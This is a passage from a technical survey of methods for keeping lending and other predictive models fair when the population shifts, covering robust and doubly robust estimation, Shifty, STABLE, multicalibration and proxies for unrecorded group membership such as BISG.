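where r is the source density divided by the target density, the inverse of the importance weight. The parameters θ and λ_a enforce the source and target constraints, and f_a is 1/g_a for group a and −1/g_b for group b. Because p appears on both sides, the algorithm finds it by binary search.

The ratio r controls how strongly the source data influences each prediction. Suppose, ignoring the λ and μ terms, that θ·x = 1 for two applicants from group B, one in each band. In the high band, r is 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the predicted chance of repayment is 92%. In the low band, which is more common in the target than in the source, r is 0.625 and the prediction is 65%. For an applicant unlike anyone in the source, r is close to zero and the prediction approaches 50%, reflecting the lack of evidence. Importance weighting would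 instead have given the few similar source applicants enormous influence.

The penalty works by separating the predictor's probability of repayment, p, from the adversary's, q: q = p / (1 − μ f_a p(1 − p)). If μ f_a = 1, for example, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.50 to an applicant to whom the adversary assigns 0.67. In the other group, μ f_a is negative, so the predictor's probability is higher than the adversary's.

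The full procedure is:

1. Estimate r for every source and target example.
2. Solve the game without the fairness penalty, use the result to guess the target labels, and record g_a and g_b.
3. Choose a value of μ. Compute p and q for every example at the current θ and λ.
4. Adjust θ until q reproduces the source averages, and λ until it reproduces g_a and g_b on the target, recomputing p and q after each adjustment.
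5. Measure the target gap using the adversary's labels. Change μ by binary search and repeat from step 3 until this gap is zero.

For a fixed μ, the problem in steps 3 and 4 is convex, so gradient steps reach the best solution. The search in step 5 assumes that, near the solution, the measured gap moves in only one direction as μ increases. A zero gap under the adversary's labels does not guarantee a zero gap under the real ones, because the adversary chooses q to maximise the loss and the penalty together, not the gap alone. The method also uses each applicant's group when making a decision.

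Rezaei and colleagues tested equal opportunity on four small datasets: COMPAS (6,167 people), German credit records (1,000), a survey of drug use (1,885) and heart records from patients with and without arrhythmia (452). They created the shift by sampling unevenly along the first principal component, the direction in which the records vary most. They tested three strengths of shift on each dataset, with ten random repeats of each. In the two stronger settings, the source distribution was displaced from the target and narrower than it, the kind of shift that importance weighting handles badly.

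The method had the lowest average gap in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those it also matched or beat the best competitor's prediction error. The six competitors included ordinary logistic regression, threshold adjustment, and fair logistic regression with and without importance weights. The fairness penalty was not always responsible for these results. On COMPAS, the best penalty weight μ was close to zero under the larger shifts, and the robust model without the penalty did almost as well.

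The density ratio is the weak point. Rezaei and colleagues estimated each density separately, using only the first two principal components, even for the heart data with its 279 features. They also added a small constant to prevent extreme ratios. Two components were enough to capture a shift they had constructed along one of those components, but a real shift could lie in any direction. Even with these constructed shifts, results on the drug data were very sensitive to the density estimates when the shift was weaker.

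There is also no sound way to tune the method, because checking a setting's effect on the target requires target labels. Rezaei and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation, which discourages large parameters, as if source and target were the same. A lender would have this problem with any of the methods here.

### Learning from a few unlabelled applicants

Density estimates are especially poor when the target sample is small. In *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) train a neural network for cases with far fewer target examples than source examples. The network uses people's group membership only during training. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the ordinary loss on the labelled source, a weighted entropy on the target, and a penalty for differences between the groups on the target.

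The entropy term comes from a short argument. With r again the source density divided by the target density, the target loss exceeds the source loss by the target average of (1 − r) times the loss at each point. Since 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), replacing it can only increase this amount. The loss at a target point depends on an unknown label, but if the true probability of each label is at most c times the model's, the expected loss there is at most c times the entropy H of the model's prediction. Entropy is highest for a prediction of 50% and zero for complete certainty. Therefore

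target loss ≤ source loss + c · target average of [e^(−r) · H]

Minimising the right-hand side makes the model's predictions more confident for people who are common in the target but rare in the source. In the two-band example, the entropy term's weight is e^(−0.625) = 0.54 for group B's low band and e^(−2.5) = 0.08 for its high band.

The bound weakens as c grows, and c must be at least 40 if the model gives repayment a probability of 1% when the true probability is 40%. Pushing predictions towards certainty can therefore weaken the bound that justifies doing so. Havaldar and colleagues first train on the source alone to get reasonable predictions, and treat c as a fixed setting. The densities in the bound describe X without the group, so the bound holds only if P(Y | X) stays fixed, whereas the paper's covariate-shift assumption is that P(Y | X, A) stays fixed.

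A second network estimates r, which avoids density estimation. It is trained to make the entropy term as large as possible, provided that r averages 1 over the target and 1/r averages 1 over the source. The true ratios satisfy both conditions, but so does r = 1 for everyone, so the network finds a worst case among many possible ratios, which may not be the true one. Training alternates between updating this network to raise the objective and updating the main network to lower it.

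Havaldar and colleagues prove that the sampling error of their objective does not depend on the size or variance of the importance weights, which is an advantage over weighting. However, the objective is only an upper bound on the target loss, and its sampling error still depends on the number of target examples, which is assumed to be small.

To enforce fairness, the method penalises the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations on the target population. A person's representation is the set of numbers that the network computes from their features before its final layers make a prediction. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's representations would have to move to match the other's, and computing it requires no labels. If the two distributions match exactly, the final layers must approve both groups at the same rate, so the penalty enforces demographic parity.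 It does not directly enforce equalised odds, the criterion that Havaldar and colleagues use in their tests, and the two criteria can conflict.

Matching representations can go wrong under what Havaldar and colleagues call asymmetric covariate shift, where one group's features change and the other's do not. Their example is online advertising, where small advertisers are rare in past data and new kinds of them appear later. The two-band market is another case, since only group B shifts. Matching on the target moves the representations of the shifted group's new members to where the stable group's are. If the shifted group's source examples land elsewhere, all the labelled examples in the shared region belong to the stable group. The final layers then make predictions for the shifted group's new members based on what they learned from the stable group. The entropy term is meant to help by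 also training the model on the shifted group's target members.

The experiments covered Adult, the drug and heart data, and Communities and Crime, with 50 runs each and shifts again built along the first principal component. On Adult, the new method had an error of about 15% and an equalised-odds gap of about 0.075, and no competitor matched it on both. On most of the datasets, it reduced the gap by a factor of 1.3 to 2 at the same accuracy. Importance weighting with KLIEP or LSIF used the same Wasserstein penalty, but the variance of its error on the drug data was up to 20 to 40 times higher. When only one group shifted, the new method was clearly better on Adult and the heart data. On Communities and Crime, an ordinary neural network did about as well.

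Rezaei and colleagues' method did consistently worse in these tests, although it had led most of the comparisons in its original paper, which included the same drug and heart data. The two papers used different fairness criteria and built the shift in different ways, and each team was evaluating its own method. Neither paper tested a naturally occurring shift, such as one to data from a later year or another state. The evidence supports using the target's unlabelled data in training, but it does not establish which method a lender should choose.

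### Combining weights with predicted outcomes

Instead of weighting, a lender could fit an outcome model to the source labels, giving each applicant's chance of repayment, and apply it to the target applicants. Doubly robust estimation combines this model m(x, a) with estimated weights:

target average of Y ≈ target average of m(X, A) + source average of ω(X, A) · (Y − m(X, A))

The last term averages to zero if the outcome model is right, whatever the weights are, and it removes the outcome model's error if the weights are right.

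Suppose the lender's outcome model and weights are both slightly wrong for group B. The model predicts repayment rates of 70% in the high band and 50% in the low band, but the true rates are 80% and 40%. The weights are 0.6 and 1.4, but should be 0.4 and 1.6. The table shows what the lender would conclude about approving only the high band.

| Estimate for group B in the target | Repayment rate | True positive rate |
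|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Weights alone | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Doubly robust | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Truth | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The combined estimate is the most accurate because its error depends on the product of the two mistakes. The same idea works for training. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) introduced a doubly robust training method, and Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, gave the first guarantees for it in finite samples. They prove that the model's excess squared error on the target is at most

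4 × (error in the weights) × (error in the outcome model) + terms that shrink as the samples grow

With importance weighting alone, the error in the weights enters the bound in full. If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), which is slow, their product shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for sampling error. For models with a fixed number of parameters and under stricter conditions, Lee and Ma obtain a faster rate that does not depend on how accurate the two estimates are. Their theorems assume that the true outcome function is among the models that training can choose from. The more general theorem also assumes that the estimated weights are bounded.

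This theory is about accuracy, and no published method appears to apply it to a fairness constraint on a shifted, unlabelled target. The necessary parts exist separately. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives doubly robust estimates of demographic parity and equal opportunity measures, but only for a single distribution. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) predict missing outcomes to estimate the fairness gaps of medical models from few labels. This roughly halved the variance of the estimates in two real audits, but the method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the audited population. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) estimates a fixed model's loss on a target without labels, but does not compare groups.

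Extending these results to a gap in true positive rates looks straightforward, because each rate is a ratio of two averages, and both can be estimated as in the table above. Training is harder because the constraint would have to hold for whichever model the search selects. A flexible search can select a model that appears to meet the constraint only because of errors in the estimated gap, just as it can with sampling noise.

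Lenders also lack some source labels, because they observe repayment only for the applicants they approved. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend doubly robust estimation to correct for both these missing labels and covariate shift. They also multiply each labelled person's weight by the inverse of the probability that someone with those features would have a recorded outcome. In a test with real intensive-care patients but simulated outcomes, they trained a model at one US hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patient populations. Their estimates were less biased than those from methods that corrected for only one problem. They did not measure fairness gaps.

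The correction assumes that the recorded features explain who has a label, and that everyone had some chance of getting one. The second assumption fails for a lender that has always rejected the low band. The lender has no repayment records for the applicants who make up most of group B in the new market, and neither weights nor an outcome model can replace those records.

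## What can be guaranteed when the target population is unknown?

A lender may have to choose a model before knowing which population it will be used on. The lender might plan branches in several regions, or want to keep the same model through a recession. Without loan applications from the target population, it cannot train on that population or compute importance weights, so any fairness guarantee has to cover a range of possible targets.

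The lender has to limit that range. Suppose the two-band lender wanted demographic parity in every possible market. In one such market, everyone in group A is in the high band and everyone in group B is in the low band, so parity requires equal approval rates for the two bands. The lender could then only approve everyone, reject everyone or choose applicants at random. Singh and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can find the best fair classifier for an unseen target without further assumptions.

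The table lists four strategies and the assumption behind each.

| Strategy | What the developer assumes about the target | What then holds there |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or refuse | Only the shares of one recorded attribute change, within stated limits | The fairness gap is within its limit, with a chosen probability |
| Train for a stable approval rate | Only the shares of the sensitive groups change | The gap is small and the overall approval rate is near a chosen level |
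| Leave out unstable features | A causal diagram correctly shows what can change | The gap is the same as in the source |
| Calibrate for many subgroups | The label rule stays fixed, and the developer's checks cover the change in inputs | Predicted probabilities are right on average |

### Certify or refuse

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a family of algorithms that return a model only if it passes a statistical test of fairness for every target population the developer considers possible. The method assumes that the proportion of people with each value of some recorded attribute changes, but that the distribution of features, labels and sensitive attributes among people with the same value does not.

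The shifting attribute need not be the sensitive one. Since a change in the sensitive groups' sizes leaves the gaps between them unchanged, the danger comes from a change in some other attribute. Suppose a lender compares men with women, who each make up half of every age group, and approves them at these rates:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50% | 30% |
| 30 and over | 60% | 60% |

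The gap in approval rates between men and women is 0.2 times the share of applicants under 30. In a source population where that share is 25%, the gap is 0.05. In a university town where it is 75%, the gap is 0.15, even though the lender approves each combination of age and sex at the same rate in both populations.

Shifty works as follows:

1. Split the labelled source data into two parts.
2. On the first part, search for a candidate model that has a low error and seems likely to pass the test in the next step.
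3. On the second part, calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's fairness gap in the target. If the developer knows the new shares of the shifting attribute, weight each person by the new share divided by the old one. If the developer knows only a range for each share, find the largest bound over all the shares in that range.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the fairness limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

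Shifty does not use the second part of the data to choose the candidate, so the bound does not have to account for the model's complexity. For any target in the range, the probability that Shifty returns a model that violates the limit is at most a level the developer chooses, such as 5%.

In the example, suppose the limit is 0.1 and the developer expects between 20% and 40% of applicants to be under 30. The largest gap in that range is 0.08. With 4,000 people in the second part of the data, sampling error raises the 95% upper bound to about 0.107, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. With 16,000 people, the bound is about 0.093 and the candidate passes. If the developer raised the top of the range to 60%, the gap itself would reach 0.12, which is above the limit, so more data would not help the candidate pass.

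An algorithm that never returned a model would also meet the guarantee, so Shifty should also be judged on how often it returns one and how accurate that model is. Giguere and colleagues tested it on Adult and on records of Brazilian university students, and report that its models avoided bias after a demographic shift, unlike those from existing methods. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) reran the experiments with the original code. They say the original paper also claims that, with enough training data, the guarantee does not reduce performance.

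In experiments by Taturyan and colleagues, Shifty greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, about the same as random guessing. On Adult, its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than an unconstrained model's. At some fairness limits, Shifty found no solution in as many as five of the ten runs on these datasets.

COMPAS has only a few thousand records, and some of the limits were as tight as 0.005, so a method that requires high confidence could not easily meet them. The simulated shifts also changed only the sizes of the sensitive groups, which cannot alter the gap between them. The experiments therefore measured the drawbacks of Shifty's protection under shifts that did not require it.

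### A stable approval rate

Taturyan and colleagues assume a shift in the shares of the sensitive groups themselves. The gaps then stay the same, but the lender's overall approval rate can change. If the lender approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the applicants,

overall approval rate = (1 − π) · r₀ + π · r₁ = r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀)

The overall approval rate is a straight line in π, group 1's share of applicants, and its slope is the demographic parity gap. In the paper's example, a model approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. It is 76% where group 1 makes up a tenth of the applicants and 60% where it makes up half. The rate is the same for every mix of groups only if the model satisfies demographic parity. Similarly, the overall true positive rate is a straight line in group 1's share of repayers, with the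 equal-opportunity gap as its slope.

An ordinary fairness constraint therefore already limits how far the overall rate can drift under this kind of shift. The new method, STABLE, also keeps the rate close to a chosen level t. It requires the average of (overall rate − t)² over a range of values of π to be at most δ, and this average has two parts:

gap² × variance of π + (average overall rate − t)²

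In the example, if π is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12 and the average overall rate is 0.6. With t = 0.6, the sum is 0.16/12 ≈ 0.013, all of it due to the gap. A model that approved 70% of both groups would have no gap, but its sum would still be 0.01 because its approval rate is 0.1 above t. Keeping the overall rate near a chosen level may matter to a lender with a fixed budget, but it does not by itself make the treatment of the two groups more equal.

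Training has three steps:

1. Draw 30 values of π. For each one, weight the source data so that the groups have those shares, and fit a logistic regression.
2. Draw 60 more values of π, and calculate the overall approval rate that each model would have at each of them.
3. Choose the mixture of models with the lowest average loss whose 60 approval rates satisfy the constraint.

The last step is a second-order cone program, which minimises a linear function while limiting the length of a vector. The vector contains the mixture's 60 deviations from t, each linear in the models' weights. The program is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights without a game between a model and its multipliers. But the deviations are linear only if the lender approves each applicant with the probability that the mixture gives, so a lender that applied a cutoff to these probabilities would lose the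 guarantee.

Taturyan and colleagues prove that the gap and the distance from t exceed their limits only by amounts that shrink as the sample and the number of test values of π grow. The result holds for every group share in the chosen range at once. Training against every distribution within a fixed distance of the source would require protection against far more kinds of shift. If group 1 makes up 20% of the source, a distance large enough to include every share from 10% to 90% also allows large changes in features and labels.

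Accuracy can suffer for two reasons. First, the program minimises the average of the models' losses, which is only an upper bound on the mixture's loss. Second, the 30 models can have similar gaps, none close to zero. The mixture can then reduce its gap only by giving weight to two constant models, one approving everyone and one approving nobody, which the method includes so that a solution always exists. On Adult, this made accuracy collapse under demographic parity. Adding 20 models trained on data with some labels deliberately flipped prevented the collapse, because their gaps varied more. On COMPAS, the extra models lowered accuracy at the tightest limits under demographic parity, so Taturyan and colleagues left them out there.

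On both datasets, STABLE kept the overall rate much closer to t than its competitors did when the group shares changed. On COMPAS, it also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the fairness gap than the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues and a post-processing method. On Adult, all the methods were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy under equal opportunity, but under demographic parity STABLE lost more accuracy than the others at small fairness gaps.

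Taturyan and colleagues also tested on real populations. They trained on 80,000 Californians from ACS Income, chose settings using three other states, and tested on 11 more, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. Every method in the table except the unconstrained model had a demographic parity limit of 0.01. The slope shows how steeply the overall rate changed with a state's share of white residents.

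| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest distance from t in any state | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Reduction | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.042 |

In its worst state, STABLE was closer to the chosen rate t than the other methods were in theirs, and it lost no accuracy. Under equal opportunity, its largest distance from t was 0.030, compared with 0.142 for the reduction. Shifty had the smallest gap, but its accuracy was low and it was far from t, which is what one would expect from a model that puts almost everyone in the same class.

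The results also contradict the assumption that the states differ only in their racial composition. Under that assumption, the slope would have matched the gap, but the unconstrained model had a large gap and a small slope, while post-processing had a small gap and the largest slope. STABLE's gap was five times the limit. People of the same race must therefore differ between states in their features, and none of the guarantees based on group shares covers such differences.

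### Leaving out unstable features

Singh and colleagues allow for changes beyond group sizes, provided that the developer can say where they occur. The developer draws the kind of causal diagram that Schrouff and colleagues used for medical models, in which arrows from a node C, here the site or period of the data, mark what can change. The model may then use a set of features S, which can include the sensitive attribute, if S meets two conditions:

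- Separating set: once S is known, C gives no further information about the label. P(Y | S) is then the same in every population.
- Stable constraint: S keeps its distribution among the people whom the fairness criterion compares. For equalised odds, for example, P(S | Y, A) must stay fixed.

Their example is a model that predicts whether someone has flu from their age group, their risk of exposure to the virus and their temperature. Age group is the sensitive attribute. The diagram has these arrows:

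- age group → flu, and exposure → flu
- flu → temperature, and age group → temperature
- site → temperature, because clinicians take it at some sites and patients at others
- site → age group, because some sites see more children

Temperature is a useful symptom, but the model has to leave it out. Among people of the same age and exposure who have a recorded temperature of 38°C, the chance of flu depends on how reliable the site's readings are. Age group and exposure form a separating set because, once they are known, neither the site's thermometers nor its mix of ages affects the chance of flu. The diagram also implies that exposure has the same distribution at every site among people of the same age group and flu status, so a constraint on equalised odds is stable. These properties hold however much the age mix and the quality of the readings change.

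The algorithm searches for such a set:

1. Train an ordinary model on every subset of the features, and rank the subsets by error on held-out source data.
2. Starting with the lowest error, use the diagram to check each subset against both conditions, and stop at the first that meets them.
3. Train a model on that subset with the fairness constraint, using only source data. If no subset meets the conditions, return no solution.

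Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so Singh and colleagues suggest first discarding features that predict little, or starting from the direct causes of the label. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that for demographic parity or equal opportunity, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier over all the targets that meet the two conditions. The proof does not cover equalised odds.

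The flu experiment used 50 simulated pairs of source and target datasets, with 2,000 people in each dataset. In the strongest shift, the disadvantaged age group grew from about half of the population to 94%, and a model with all the features lost much of its accuracy. Dropping temperature protected accuracy but not equalised odds. Adding the fairness constraint reduced the violation with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was weak, there was little change to guard against, and dropping temperature made the model less accurate.

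A second experiment predicted acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive-care patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Singh and colleagues split the patients randomly into source and target groups. To create a shift, they removed half of the women from the source, which lowered their share from 40% to 25%, and deleted the results of one blood test for half of the target patients. Models that did not use this test ranked patients better in the target. Adding the fairness constraint reduced the violation of equalised odds by 47%, while a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 0.8%. The results also depended on how the models filled in missing test values. Because the shift was exactly the one in the diagram, the experiment shows only that the method works when the diagram is right.

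Developers rarely know that their causal diagram is correct. Without labelled target data, nobody can test the separating-set condition or the conditions for equal opportunity and equalised odds. If the developer leaves out an arrow, the algorithm may certify an unstable feature as stable. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that variables are independent only where there is good evidence for it, so that the algorithm gives no guarantee, rather than a false one, when knowledge is missing. Data from several sites can also help to check a diagram, but only for the changes seen across those sites.

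The conditions also exclude many common shifts, because they rule out changes in direct causes of the label other than the sensitive attribute. In the flu example, they do not hold if exposure becomes more common within an age group. In lending, they do not hold if the model uses income and incomes fall within a group.

### Calibration for many populations at once

Multicalibration constrains the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of repayment do repay. A model can be calibrated overall but still overestimate one group's chances and underestimate another's. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection.

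Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, use a general definition. Let f(X) be the predicted probability of repayment, and let H be a collection of functions that the developer wants to check. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every h in H,

|average of h(X, f(X)) · (f(X) − Y)| < α

To check one subgroup within one range of predictions, let h be 1 for members of the subgroup whose predictions fall in that range and 0 for everyone else. The tolerance α applies to an average over all applicants, so it protects small subgroups less. If α is 0.01 and h selects 5% of the applicants, their predictions can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points on average.

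A procedure called boosting can correct any existing model:

1. Sort applicants into ranges by their current predictions. In each range, fit a simple model, called the auditor, to the errors.
2. On a validation set, find the auditor's correction that matches the errors best. Stop if the match is below the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, adjust the predictions by a small multiple of that correction and return to the first step.

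Multicalibration can protect against a shift because the functions h work like importance weights. Under covariate shift, the average error in the target is the source average of w(X) · (f(X) − Y), where w is the importance weight. If w is among the functions in H, the developer has already made this average small without knowing the target. Kim and colleagues (2022) called this property universal adaptability. A single model trained on the source can estimate average outcomes in many targets about as well as separate estimates weighted for each target.

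In the two-band example, suppose a model gives everyone in group B a 60% chance of repayment. That is right on average in the source, but in the target, where most of the group is in the low band, only 48% repay. A model that is also calibrated within each band has to predict 80% for the high band and 40% for the low band. Its average prediction in the target is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, which matches the actual repayment rate. Its average would also be correct for any other mix of bands.

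Ye and Li extend the theory to targets that H covers only approximately. In its simplest form, their result is

average error in the target ≤ K · (distance from w to the nearest h/C in H) + α/C

where C is a scaling constant, K limits the typical size of the prediction errors within the source, and distance is the root mean square difference over the source. If the developer had checked only group B's overall average, the nearest available weight would be 1 for everyone. The true weights of 0.4 and 1.6 are both 0.6 away from it, and the uniform prediction of 60% is wrong by 0.2 in each band. With α close to zero, the bound is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, exactly the difference between 60% and 48%.

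They also show that for calibration within subgroups to carry over to the target, H has to contain the possible shifts multiplied by the subgroups. The developer therefore has to check combinations of group and band. Checking each band across all applicants and each group across all bands would not be enough in general, because the model could still be wrong for group B's low band.

The choice of auditor matters for the same reason. Ye and Li prove that boosting, run to its limit, covers every sum of the auditor's corrections, so a series of small decision trees can cover much more complicated shifts than any one tree. In simulations with nonlinear subgroups and shifts not specified in advance, decision-tree auditors substantially reduced bias and error. Linear auditors and those that added a constant to each range of predictions helped little. Group-specific errors remained when the auditor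 had no access to group membership or related features.

Using finer subgroups and ranges improved calibration but slightly increased the overall error, and running the procedure for too long made the model fit noise. Ye and Li tested shift only on simulated data, but they cite earlier studies in which multicalibrated models matched and often beat estimates based on weighting.

However, calibration in every subgroup does not make approval rates or true positive rates equal across groups. The two-band model that predicts 80% and 40% is perfectly calibrated in both bands and both groups, in the source and in the target. A lender that approves everyone with a predicted chance above 50% has unequal approval rates and true positive rates in the target, because the groups differ in the share of members above the cutoff. Deng and colleagues (2023) generalised multicalibration by replacing f(X) −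 Y with other quantities, and Ye and Li note that this version can also target equal false positive rates.

Once applications arrive, the lender can add up calibrated probabilities to estimate each group's true positive rate and adjust its decisions before any loan comes due. This requires that the label rule has not changed, that the predictions are calibrated among both the approved and the rejected applicants in each group, and that the lender has a record of each applicant's group.

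## Can inferred group membership stand in for recorded membership?

Many lenders have no record of their applicants' groups, even in a market they have served for years. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that US lenders may collect race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants but not from people applying for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lack the data because collecting it is expensive and some patients don't reveal their race for fear of discrimination. Lenders may invite applicants to volunteer their race, but only to check compliance with the law (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*), and those records leave out everyone who declines.

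In 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed every reference to disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center lists three major changes in the rule, none of which lifts the limits on asking about race. KPMG (2026) reports that the CFPB also narrowed a 2023 rule on small-business lending, under which lenders were to record the race and sex of business owners. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to measure gaps between groups, and measuring them is no easier than before.

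European law is more permissive in some cases. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

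### Guessing from a surname and an address

When group membership is not recorded, a developer can use a group proxy, which is a guess at a person's group, or a probability of membership, based on their other features. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) distinguishes proxies for a specific attribute, such as predicted gender, from groupings that the method itself produces.

The best-known proxy in US lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, and applies Bayes's rule:

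P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in 10,000 members of group B but 1 in 10,000 members of group A. The surname gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of group B, and the neighbourhood multiplies them by 3. A resident with that surname therefore has an 82% chance of belonging to group B.

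The CFPB relied on BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because studies of mortgage data, which records applicants' race, had found that such proxies tend to overstate the gap between groups.

### Why the likeliest group gives the wrong gap

Analysts often turn BISG's probabilities into labels. They assign a person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds a threshold, and they exclude from the analysis anyone with no probability above it.

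Chen, Kallus and colleagues show with a small example how inferring group membership from neighbourhood can exaggerate a gap in approval rates. Group A makes up 70 of the 100 applicants in a high-income neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in a low-income one, and group B makes up the rest. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the analyst assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the measured rates are 100% and 0%.

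The labels are wrong for 30% of people, and the errors are tied to the lender's decisions. The lender approved every member of group B whom the analyst counts as group A. Mislabelling a random 30% of each group would have had the opposite effect. The measured approval rates would have been 58% and 42%, and the gap would have shrunk to 16 points.

The alternative is to keep the probabilities and count each person towards both groups, so an applicant from the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of group B. This weighted estimate gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%, but only because neighbours get the same decision regardless of group. In the second policy below, also from the paper, the lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one. The third policy swaps the groups' rates within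 each neighbourhood. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Who does better within a neighbourhood | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group A | 30 | 54 | 22 |

With Z as the proxy features, the error in the weighted approval rate for a group a is

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval, given Z) / P(A=a)

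If members of the advantaged group also do better than their neighbours from other groups, the covariance is positive for the advantaged group and the weighted estimate understates the gap. This would happen where the lender treats neighbours of different races differently.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract as the proxy. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The bias from labels tended to shrink at lower thresholds, but only because two opposing errors partly cancelled out. At a threshold of 0.9, 63% of applicants got no label.

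### What exact probabilities leave open

More data would not remove this uncertainty. Kallus and colleagues consider an analyst with two datasets of unlimited size. One contains decisions, outcomes and proxy features, and the other contains proxy features and groups, but individuals can't be linked across them. For example, with neighbourhood as the proxy, the analyst knows exactly what share of each neighbourhood belongs to each group and what share the lender approved, but not what share of each group within the neighbourhood was approved.

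For example, a lender might have 100 applicants with the same proxy features, of whom 60 belong to group 1, and approve 50 of the 100. Only 40 applicants are outside group 1, so at least 10 of the approved applicants must be in it, and all 50 could be. Group 1's approval rate is therefore between 16.7% (10/60) and 83.3% (50/60). At the lower end, the lender approved all 40 of the other applicants, and at the upper end it approved none, so the same data are consistent with a gap between the groups' approval rates of 83 percentage points in either direction.

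In general, if a share p of such a cell belongs to a group and the lender approves a share r, the share that is both in the group and approved lies between

max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r)

With two groups, combining the extremes over all cells gives the exact range of possible demographic parity gaps. For the second policy in the table, the range is −14 to 94 points, so an analyst who knows only the neighbourhoods cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate.

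Kallus and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, the data determine this gap only if the proxy features perfectly predict either the group or the decision in almost every cell. Otherwise the data give a range of possible values, which still shows that a gap exists if it excludes zero. The weighted estimate assumes that group and decision are unrelated within each cell, which is seldom realistic when the proxy features are only surname and address. In their mortgage study, the ranges were wide when the proxies were location and income, and assuming that rates vary smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. In a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges.

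A developer can do better than an outside analyst by building the proxy from all the features the model uses. Everyone with the same features gets the same decision, so exact membership probabilities give the exact gap in demographic parity. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because people with the same features can differ in whether they repay. Suppose 100 approved applicants have identical features, 60 of them belong to group 1, and 80 would repay. Group 1 could include anywhere from 40 to 60 of the repayers.

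### Training on substitute groups

The simplest way to train with a proxy is to apply the fairness constraint to the proxy groups. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, prove a limited guarantee for this approach. The guarantee assumes that some models satisfy both the proxy constraints and the true ones, that both sets of constraints are convex, and that the loss rises equally fast in every direction from its minimum. Adding the proxy constraints then cannot move the trained model farther from the models that satisfy both sets. But it may not move the model closer to meeting the true constraints, and imposing many strict proxy constraints can leave the true groups worse off.

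The experiments adjusted already-trained models by adding a constant to the scores of each proxy group. Most aimed for accurate coverage, which requires each group's rate of positive predictions to match its rate of positive labels. The table gives the average error across the true groups on held-out data, in percentage points.

| Criterion and true groups | Proxy groups | No adjustment | Adjusted by proxy group | Adjusted by true group |
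|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, size of business | Number of photos | 9.3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
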